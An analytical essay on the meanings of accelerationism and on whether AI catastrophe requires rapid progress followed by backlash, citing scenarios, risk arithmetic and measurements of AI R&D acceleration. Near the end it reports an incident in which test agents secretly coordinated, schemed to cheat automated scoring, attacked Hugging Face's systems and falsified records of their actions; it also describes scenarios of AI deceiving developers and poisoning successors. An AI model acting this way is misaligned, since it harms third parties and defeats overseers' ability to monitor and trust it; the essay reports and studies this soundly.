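# Accelerationism and the argument that catastrophe requires rapid technological progress

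## The meanings of accelerationism

Accelerationism is a family of views that favour speeding up technological or capitalist change, for very different reasons. Officials and journalists now use the word mostly for neo-Nazis who hope that violence will bring society down and for people in the technology industry who want artificial intelligence (AI) to advance as fast as possible. The word began as a critic's label for a strand of French philosophy and later became associated with an English philosopher who expected machines to replace humanity. It also appears in arguments about how technology might end in disaster, where it causes confusion because a person can want faster progress without holding any particular theory of what makes progress dangerous.

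### Land and the Warwick group

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described capitalism as dissolving inherited customs, so that food or sex becomes one more thing for sale, and then replacing those customs with new fixed arrangements. They called the first movement deterritorialization and the second reterritorialization. In a passage that accelerationists have quoted ever since, they wondered whether the revolutionary course might be to push deterritorialization further instead of withdrawing from the market.

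Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, kept the first movement and dropped the second. In 1995 he and the "cyberfeminist" philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction, dance music and the occult. Land saw capitalism as a feedback loop. Trade pays for machines, machines make trade more productive, and the proceeds buy better machines, so the process accelerates. Since Land recognised no second movement to steady the loop, he expected it to continue until it produced an intelligence greater than ours, which would turn on the humans who tried to keep it serving them. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in 1994, a line that opens d'Ancona's portrait of him, *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

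Vincent Lê, a philosopher who has written a book on Land, argues in Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026) that Land kept a single motive through his changes of politics. Land wanted to attack human narcissism, the habit of treating reality as though it revolved around us. Around 1988 he looked to an insurrection against capitalism to break that habit. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism's own technology would do this better, because a superintelligence would show human thought to be small and temporary. On Lê's reading, Land saw that the process could lead to human extinction, and this was close to being its appeal.

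Land resigned from Warwick, suffered a breakdown and resurfaced in Shanghai, where he became a leading writer of the neo-reactionary movement, which rejects democracy and equality. He objects to democratic politics partly because it slows the process down. His tone has changed since the 1990s. In October 2025 he told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that acceleration "isn't progress" and that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that don't apply to it. In his view, people cannot command the process and can only move with it. Saying that Land welcomes the end of humanity is therefore a little too simple, because he now seems to think it makes no difference whether anyone welcomes it. He still advises people not to resist.

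### Noys and the left

Land did not call his philosophy accelerationism. Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, borrowed the term from Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967) and used it in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) to criticize Deleuze, Guattari and some of their French contemporaries. Noys understood them as hoping to defeat capitalism by making it more extreme, on the principle of "the worse the better". He did not explicitly apply the term to Land until a second book, in 2014.

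Left-wing bloggers were arguing over the same ideas at the time. *Nowhere Fast*, by the blogger xenogothic, traces the debate's urgency to the 2008 financial crash, when capitalism visibly failed and nothing replaced it. Many of the participants would have rejected Noys's slogan. Deleuze and Guattari had written that contradictions sustain social systems rather than destroy them, and if that is right, deepening capitalism's crises is unlikely to end it. Accelerationists never agreed on whether they wanted to deepen them. Armen Avanessian and Maya Kronic co-edited the movement's main anthology in 2014, but Avanessian holds that all accelerationist thought seeks to aggravate capitalism's contradictions, while Kronic holds that no accelerationist author has ever proposed this.

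Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out the programme of left accelerationism in 2013. They proposed to take over the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built, automate much of human work, and use the result to get beyond an economic system they considered stagnant. The programme assumes that technology can keep advancing quickly without the market competition that now drives it. Land denied this. In a passage that appears in Cosmonaut's *The Future is the Past* (2018), he called the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial" and compared the project to Leninism without the market concessions that Lenin made in the 1920s. *The Future is the Past* is unsympathetic to Land but concedes that the left accelerationists resemble the utopian planners of Chilean socialism. If competition is what makes technology advance quickly, then removing competition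 would slow it down, and slowing it down would be hard while competition lasts.

### The far right

Militant accelerationism has little to do with technology. In the 1970s and 1980s the American neo-Nazis Joseph Tommasi and James Mason gave up on winning public support and argued for terror to destroy a society they judged beyond repair. Users of online forums revived Mason's writings in the 2010s and began to call the strategy accelerationism, a word they probably picked up through the overlap between Land's neo-reactionary circle and the wider online right. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to the idea. When Australia's security agency raised the country's terrorism threat level in August 2024, its director-general named accelerationists among the threats, as Lê recounts in Aeon.

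According to xenogothic, far-right accelerationists want to strengthen the existing system against the left by provoking it into defending itself. This is hard to reconcile with what the killers and their publicists have written. The Christchurch manifesto treats stability as the enemy, and most researchers describe the goal as collapse followed by a white ethnostate.

### Effective accelerationism

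The newest branch dates from 2022, when a few pseudonymous Twitter users began to promote "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put much of its effort into preventing disasters from AI. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified "Beff Jezos", the best known of the e/acc founders, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.

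E/acc is the view that unrestricted technological progress, above all in AI, is good for humanity. Verdon bases this view on physics. The universe tends towards greater entropy, or disorder, and according to a theory he takes from the physicist Jeremy England, living things contribute to this tendency by using up energy. Verdon concludes that civilisation should use as much energy as it can and spread into space. This conclusion does not follow, because a physical tendency, even a real one, gives nobody a reason to assist it.

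Most of the movement's followers probably care more about the economic case, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He argues that a good society needs economic growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Population growth is slowing and resources are limited, which leaves technology. He thinks markets produce it best because they draw on knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no central planner could collect. He expects AI and cheap energy to reinforce each other until material goods cost very little. Andreessen also writes that more technology can solve any problem and that slowing AI down will cause deaths. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 per cent of the manifesto's 108 or so statements, but his objections included Andreessen's treatment of the risk that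 AI could destroy humanity.

Andreessen took ideas from Land as well as the word. His manifesto lists Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and its section "The Techno-Capital Machine" describes Land's feedback loop under another name. But Andreessen calls the machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". He presents this more as an article of faith than as a conclusion; the political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "We believe" in the text.

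These ideas have spread well beyond the people who put "e/acc" in their social media profiles. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, finds that SpaceX's pitch to investors before its June 2026 share sale expressed the belief that building superhuman AI quickly is a moral imperative. Maréchal is hostile to such beliefs and calls them cult-like, but their use in a pitch to investors in general is fair evidence that they are no longer fringe.

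| Current | What its adherents want to speed up | What they expect to follow | Attitude to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and the Warwick group | Capitalism and the technology it drives | Machine intelligence that replaces humanity | Accept it; in the 1990s, celebrated it |
| Left accelerationism | Automation, outside capitalist control | A post-capitalist society with less work | Neither welcome nor expect it |
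| Militant accelerationism | Social conflict, through violence | Collapse, then a white ethnostate | Welcome collapse as a means |
| Effective accelerationism | Technology and markets, AI above all | Abundance and expansion into space | Mostly deny that AI will bring it |

### One forecast, two valuations

Land and pessimists about AI both think that competition is driving companies to build machines more capable than humans, and that such machines could displace us for good. The pessimists regard this as the worst thing that could happen, and Land does not. Their forecasts also differ in a way that matters for policy, because most pessimists believe that people could still prevent this outcome, whereas Land regards resistance as futile.

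Effective accelerationists generally consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible. They add that, if it were not, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain the danger better than any government could. The second claim deserves more attention because it describes how the danger would be contained and contradicts Land, who expects the same competition to displace humans.

The camps are not entirely distinct. *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (The Irish Times, 2025) distinguishes a utopian hope that superintelligence would cure every disease and fix the climate from a dark version in which it overthrows us. Andreessen fits the utopian version. Verdon is harder to place, since he cares about intelligent life whether human or machine and has considered the idea that natural selection could lead AI to replace us as the dominant species.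 Someone who thinks that way may deny that AI will cause a catastrophe only because he does not consider human extinction to be one.

### Pace, level, catastrophe and backlash

Catastrophe here means human extinction or comparably severe and lasting harm to civilisation. Extinction counts even if admirable machines survive us. The term excludes recessions and wars from which the world recovers within a few decades.

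Pace and capability level are also easy to confuse. Pace is how quickly AI capabilities grow, while capability level is what AI systems can do at a given time, however quickly they got there. Suppose that AI systems can check invoices today and will be able to do everything an accountant does in either two years or twenty. Once they can, the capability level is the same in both cases, and so is every danger that depends on level alone, such as the system's usefulness to an embezzler. But the society around them is very different. After twenty years, young people have long since chosen other careers and tax authorities have rewritten their rules several times, whereas after two years, students who enrolled in accountancy courses at the start have not yet graduated.

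Land has always been interested in pace. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he predicts that people will be too slow to deal with the process coherently. But his forecast of human replacement is mainly about how intelligent machines become, since machines that far exceed human intelligence could push us aside even if they took a century to arrive. Much of the pessimists' case also depends more on the machines' intelligence than on how soon they arrive.

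Backlash means organised opposition to a technology, through votes, law, protest, lawsuits or violence, in response to its effects or to fear of them. Unease that people report to a pollster becomes backlash only when they act on it, for example by voting down a data centre or suing the company. Backlash in this sense may be wise or unwise.

According to the precondition argument, the worst outcomes of the AI era require very fast growth in AI capabilities followed by a political or social backlash against it. The main competing views are that the danger comes from rapid progress alone, from slow or moderate progress, or, as the investor Peter Thiel argues, from too little progress.

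No single author seems to have defended the whole precondition argument, and accelerationists do not have to believe it. In "Meltdown", a text from the mid-1990s, Land imagined Western governments fighting to hold back a technological explosion centred on China, but he had machines replacing humanity whether or not anyone fought them. Militant accelerationists want to cause collapse through terrorism, which does not require AI. The argument is awkward for effective accelerationists because it makes the speed they want one of the two conditions for disaster, though they could accept it and blame only the backlash. Opponents who want to slow AI down could accept it just as easily, since it implies that the disaster would not happen without rapid progress.

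## The argument premise by premise

The parts of the precondition argument that different authors have defended fit together into four premises. The wording is a reconstruction.

1. Fast growth in AI capabilities creates dangers that slower growth to the same capability level would not.
2. Fast growth provokes a backlash.
3. The backlash turns a danger that people could have managed into the worst outcome.
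4. No comparably bad outcome can come about without both fast growth and a backlash.

The first three premises describe one route to disaster, and someone could accept them all while believing there are many others. Only premise 4 excludes the other routes, and it nearly restates the argument's conclusion. This doesn't make the argument worthless, but a defender has to show, for each of the other routes, that it is blocked or leads to a much less bad outcome.

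Of published work, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a scenario by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, comes closest to the whole chain. Barak imagines heavy job losses that people blame on AI, fairly or not. The public turns against AI and data centre construction slows, so computing power runs short and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and bars all new models from general release, so the most advanced systems are used only for the companies' own research and for national security. China turns away from open models and starts a secret programme. Each side fears the other, much as in the race to build the hydrogen bomb, until one believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

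The backlash in this scenario fits premise 3, because the country survives the terrorist attack and the war comes later, after the restrictions have moved the most capable systems out of public view. But Barak does not accept premise 4. He offers the scenario as one example of a "hot mess", a disaster with many contributing causes and no single culprit, and guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through a hot mess of some kind. Backlash is only one of the causes he lists, and he also describes routes that don't need it, including terrorism with AI-designed weapons, loss of control over AI systems and the seizure of power by a few people.

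Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, accept part of the argument but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that sudden mass unemployment would turn workers against AI, whereas gradual displacement might not, which supports premise 2. But they want this backlash to happen, because they think it could win a lasting ban on research into advanced AI and that such a ban offers a better chance of survival than the alternatives. They concede that the anger could help authoritarians, and that lifting a ban could release dangerous systems all at once. Accepting premise 2 therefore does little to settle whether a backlash would make things worse.

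### Three readings of "precondition"

A precondition is a necessary condition, meaning the outcome does not happen without it. A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, being a mammal is necessary for being a whale. It is not sufficient, since dogs are mammals too. The precondition argument is about necessity, so its defenders can admit that most episodes of fast growth and backlash would end without disaster.

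The statement that catastrophe requires rapid technological progress could still mean any of three things:

- An AI catastrophe requires a high capability level.
- An AI catastrophe requires a high pace.
- An AI catastrophe requires a high pace and then a backlash.

The claim about capability level is close to trivial. AI that cannot do enough damage to end civilisation will not end it, and if "high" only means "high enough to do that", no evidence could count against the claim. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, makes the claim more specific in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team examined how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases to exterminate humanity. They concluded that AI would fail unless it had four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that would do the killing,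 the ability to win human help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. These requirements concern what the AI wants and can do, not how quickly it acquired its abilities or whether anyone protested along the way.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), examines an argument that also does not depend on rapid progress. It has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper considers a period of a few thousand years, so the argument would be only slightly weaker if dangerous systems took two centuries to arrive. It then looks for ways in which either premise might fail. One is a worldwide ban on AI research, so the paper treats a successful backlash as a way to survive.

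Anyone who thinks that catastrophe requires rapid progress has to defend the claim that the same systems would be fairly safe if they arrived slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a kind of disaster that seems not to require speed, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economies and political institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Adding the backlash makes the claim stronger, because each extra requirement gives critics another way to refute it. A catastrophe after slow growth would be a counterexample, and so would one that followed fast growth but took a contented public by surprise. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide the ways AI could lead to everyone's death into five types: those nobody intends, and those intended by a state, another institution, an individual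 or the AI itself. They point out that humanity has to block all five to survive. A defender of the strong claim would have to show that none of the five can happen without both a burst of growth and a backlash.

People can move from the trivial claim to the strong one without noticing. Almost everyone will agree that an AI catastrophe would require a great deal of progress in AI. They can then easily feel that they have also agreed to a claim about the speed of that progress, or even about protest.

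Even if the strong claim were true and a backlash came before every catastrophe, this would not show that backlash does any harm. Dangerous technologies might attract protest and also cause disasters for reasons unconnected with the protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar puzzle, in which the presence of a woman named Solange is a reliable sign of a good seminar. Her contributions may make the seminars good, or she may be good at choosing seminars. If protesters are good at choosing dangerous technologies to protest against, silencing them will not make anything safer. The argument therefore needs premise 3, which concerns what a backlash causes, as well as premise 4.

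If premise 4 fails, the other three may still describe something worth preventing. *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) includes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's example of a house fire, which shows how one effect can have several possible causes. A short circuit can burn a house down if there is oxygen and no sprinkler system. So can an arsonist with petrol and oxygen, or a burning tree that falls on the roof. Each combination is enough to destroy the house, but none is necessary. A high capability level resembles the oxygen, which the short circuit and the arsonist both need. Fast growth followed by a backlash is more like the short circuit. Preventing it may be worthwhile, just as repairing the wiring is, but catastrophe could still happen in other ways.

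### Which outcomes count as the worst

The argument also needs a ranking of outcomes. The main candidates for the worst are extinction, permanent tyranny, a ruinous war and permanent stagnation, and writers on catastrophe rank them differently.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. This includes an endless tyranny that makes its subjects thoroughly miserable, but not one whose subjects live tolerably well. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a world in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people much freedom in their private lives.

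Some authors consider tyranny at least as grave as extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's category of an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" and concludes that one that lasted forever could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2008), estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He also warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could help bring about totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat.

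Whether war provides any example for the argument can depend on which outcomes count as the worst. Vermeer's team found that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. Barak's scenario, which ends with a first strike, probably doesn't qualify if only extinction counts, but it may well qualify if the worst outcomes include wars from which civilisation never recovers.

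Stagnation is harder to classify, because the same event can count as a rescue or a disaster. Cappelen and his co-authors include a permanent ban on advanced AI among the ways humanity might survive. For someone who shares Thiel's belief that the main danger is too little progress, the ban could be the catastrophe.

Counting more outcomes among the worst tends to help premise 3 and hurt premise 4. If permanent tyranny counts, for example, it is easier to see how a backlash could lead to one of the worst outcomes, since a worldwide ban might need a very powerful government to enforce it. But a small group with sole control of advanced AI might also impose a permanent tyranny without any backlash. If only extinction counts, a defender has fewer rival routes to exclude, but it is much harder to explain how votes and lawsuits would lead to everyone's death. A defender needs a ranking of outcomes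 on which a backlash leads to the worst ones and almost nothing else does, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

Disagreement about what to count also makes published estimates of risk hard to use. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a doomsday, ranging from Elon Musk's 20 per cent or so to safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent. Some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the figure at 10 to 20 per cent, calls all such numbers wild guesses.

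### An example with invented numbers

Invented numbers can show how the premises bear on policy, though they should not be mistaken for estimates. Suppose the chance of fast growth is 0.6 and, if growth is fast, the chance of a backlash is 0.5. Suppose also that the chance of the worst outcome is 0.10 with fast growth and a backlash, 0.04 with fast growth but no backlash, and 0.02 with slow growth. The total risk is found by multiplying the chance of each scenario by the chance of the worst outcome in that scenario, then adding the results.

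| Course of events | Chance that it happens | Risk of the worst outcome if it does | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, then backlash | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Fast growth, no backlash | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Slow growth | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.050 |

Of the total risk of 0.05, 0.03 comes from scenarios with a backlash, so backlash is the main route to the worst outcome. It is not a precondition, because two-fifths of the risk remains without it. The numbers fit premise 1, since fast growth is more dangerous than slow growth even without a backlash, and premise 3, since a backlash raises the risk from 0.04 to 0.10. They contradict premise 4, which would be true only if the figures of 0.04 and 0.02 were both about zero.

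Now suppose that a government could prevent the backlash without changing anything else. The total risk would fall by only 0.018, to 0.032, rather than by the full 0.03, because the risk is still 0.04 in a world with fast growth and no backlash. Making all growth slow would reduce the total further, to 0.02.

That advantage depends on the slow-growth figure. If it were 0.06 instead of 0.02, slowing down would still reduce the total risk slightly, from 0.066 to 0.06. The total under present policy would rise from 0.05 to 0.066 because growth already had a 0.4 chance of being slow. The break-even point is 0.07, the average of the two risks under fast growth. If the slow-growth figure is higher than that, slowing down makes the worst outcome more likely.

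| Risk under slow growth | Total if nothing changes | Total if nobody starts a backlash | Total if all growth is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| 0.06 | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| 0.09 | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

Someone who accepts the precondition argument has to put the risk of catastrophe under slow growth near zero, which makes slowing down appear to remove almost all the risk. On the strict version, fast growth without a backlash carries almost no risk either, so preventing the backlash would work just as well, and the choice between the two policies would depend on their drawbacks. If the risk under slow growth is 0.06, preventing the backlash is the better policy, and at 0.09 slowing down is worse than doing nothing. Two people who agree completely about fast growth could therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree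 about slow growth.

The figure is also hard to estimate. It has to describe a world that somebody has deliberately slowed, which may be more dangerous than one where AI research turned out to be difficult. If a government slows AI because angry voters demand it, the backlash itself caused the slowdown, and the example has no row for that case. The figure also depends on the period it covers. Over twenty years, slow growth may look safe only because the dangerous systems have not arrived yet. Over a hundred years they may arrive anyway, and the risk could then rise more under slow growth than under fast growth, because fast growth would have brought those systems within the first twenty.

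## Whether speed is itself a danger

Premise 1 is that fast growth creates dangers of its own. This can be true only if some of the work that would make AI models safer, or prepare the world for them, takes months or years no matter how quickly engineers build the models.

### What takes time

Part of safety research is finding out what a new model can do, noticing how it misbehaves, tracing the behaviour to something in its training and changing the training. Researchers then have to check that the model has stopped misbehaving and hasn't just learned to hide it. Most of these steps can't begin until the one before has finished, and even finding out what a model can do has become difficult. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. The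 organisation couldn't say how much longer, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

Outside reviews are slow too. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models that Anthropic had sixteen weeks earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months. If such work takes four months, a company that releases a stronger model once a year has eight months to act on the findings, while one that does so every three months has already replaced the model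 by the time the findings are ready.

People are becoming the slowest part of the process at AI companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can accept the delay or let AI systems check each other's work, and competition gives it a reason to avoid the delay.

Rapid progress is also a problem for governments because they decide on fixed schedules. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries and upheavals of the century after 1925 happening in a single decade. In their scenario, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's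 ultimatum.

If human thought sped up tenfold as well, history would simply run faster and end in the same place. But people can't think ten times as fast, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest another way to picture the decade: technology advances at its usual rate, but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have timetables that are hard to shorten. The US drug regulator has to give 15 days' notice of an advisory committee meeting, which may be one reason why the meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Legislation takes much longer. In the several years that Congress can need to pass a law, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects AI to go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic.)

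MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast progress would pose distinctive problems, for which people should prepare. They say explicitly that they are not arguing it would be worse than progress at the normal rate. Premise 1 requires only that such problems exist. The conclusion that the world should slow down also requires that hurried decisions do more harm than speed prevents, a question that the models of total risk address.

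### When AI builds AI

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, could make fast progress much faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems. The loop can run quickly when the improvements are in software, since a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require new factories.

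Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy discoveries. Economists compare the two effects with a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. If AI did all the research and r were below 1, progress would gradually slow. At exactly 1 it would continue at a steady rate, and above 1 it would accelerate. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

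Other bottlenecks may well hold back an explosion in AI progress. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, software improvements alone probably couldn't sustain the explosion. Training runs, which can take three months or more, could also slow it. The estimates rest on limited data. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they expect newer systems to be approaching it.

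Even a modest version of the loop would shorten the time between a warning and the next, stronger system. Suppose that a model deceives its developers and they need two months to find out why. If they start training its successor in six months, they can use what they learn. If the model has done most of the work on a successor that is due in six weeks, they may pass the fault on before they understand it. Fewer people may also be able to understand it, because researchers who no longer do the research lose the expertise they need to spot problems. Chan and colleagues add that a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, might deliberately "poison" the development of its successors.

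### Two scenarios from 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published AI 2027, a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company uses each generation of AI agents to speed up the research that produces the next. In the autumn of 2027 its researchers find evidence that the newest system is deceiving them, while a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company returns to a weaker system that people can monitor, and humanity survives.

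In AI 2027, caution looks too risky to the committee because a proper investigation could use up its entire two-month lead. News of the danger leaks and causes a public outcry, but the disaster follows from the decision to press on. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, ridiculed the scenario, arguing that mature fields of research run into diminishing returns and that AI progress was already slowing. Diminishing returns are real, but progress has since sped up.

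*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a scenario in which an AI system can replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. Superintelligence follows six months to three years later, and at least three companies are within six months of each other. Developers can control their current systems well enough to make them enormously useful, but have no reliable way to control the next ones. Several dangers grow at once, including war between countries, an engineered pandemic, a seizure of power by a company or a state, and rogue AI. Everyone acts under time pressure and for understandable reasons, and eventually one of the dangers becomes a catastrophe. Hobbhahn calls this his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole.

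Speed is dangerous here because it makes problems coincide. A government that could handle a pandemic threat one decade and an arms race the next may fail if both peak in the same year. But Hobbhahn's argument also depends on the transition being slow enough that humans keep much of their influence and no company pulls decisively ahead. A faster transition might replace the chaos with a single winner, which would also be dangerous.

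Hobbhahn's scenario supports premise 1 and weakens premise 4. In it, the average citizen dislikes AI, but no social movement is strong enough to force drastic action, and the catastrophe happens.

### How fast AI is advancing

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). "Led" means that Claude completed the work with only high-level human supervision. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it is hardly independent.

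The share of the work Claude does is also different from how much faster the whole gets done. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the remaining tasks one after another at their old speed, the whole would go only about a third faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Progress would speed up less than the researchers because experiments also need computing power, which doesn't increase when people work faster.

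METR tried to measure progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Using an index that combines many tests of AI capability, they found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

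AI was already progressing quickly during METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, around the time that companies began to train models to reason at length before they answer. So AI progress can speed up sharply with little recursive self-improvement. Another common measure of progress, the length of task that AI can reliably complete, now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

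Whether the loop can continue depends partly on "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the part that concerns experiments. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting data to train a model on. The AI under test proposed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single advanced chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same AI coder and the same computing budget. The best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

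A model's score depends on how much computing it needs to match the expert. If the expert reaches a result in 40 hours and the model does so in 20, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' scores have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

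The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no such acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the 540 model submissions they examined, or in the human experts' submissions. Experts were better at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The tasks had clear scores that took only minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of this.

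On this evidence, AI is making research faster but not yet much more original. The added speed may be enough to support premise 1, because a company that reaches the same results sooner also leaves less time between models.

### Amodei's reasons and the Hugging Face incident

Amodei had long thought that a pause made little sense, but in September 2026 he changed his mind about slowing down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, he writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Second, he points to an incident in July in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

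Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart, and unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They divided up work on schemes to cheat the automated scoring, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn more about how the scoring worked. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, always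 on a small scale.

Poor supervision is the simplest explanation for the incident, and it isn't obvious that speed was to blame. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to a shared message board, and that the company detected this only after the attack. A commenter on an essay about the incident asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. A company could make that mistake at any pace, though haste makes it more likely. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside the scope of METR's report, so the report doesn't establish how much haste contributed.

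Capability level also mattered. The agents sent their first messages on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. They worked quickly because of their capabilities, and would have been just as quick if OpenAI had spent twenty years developing them.

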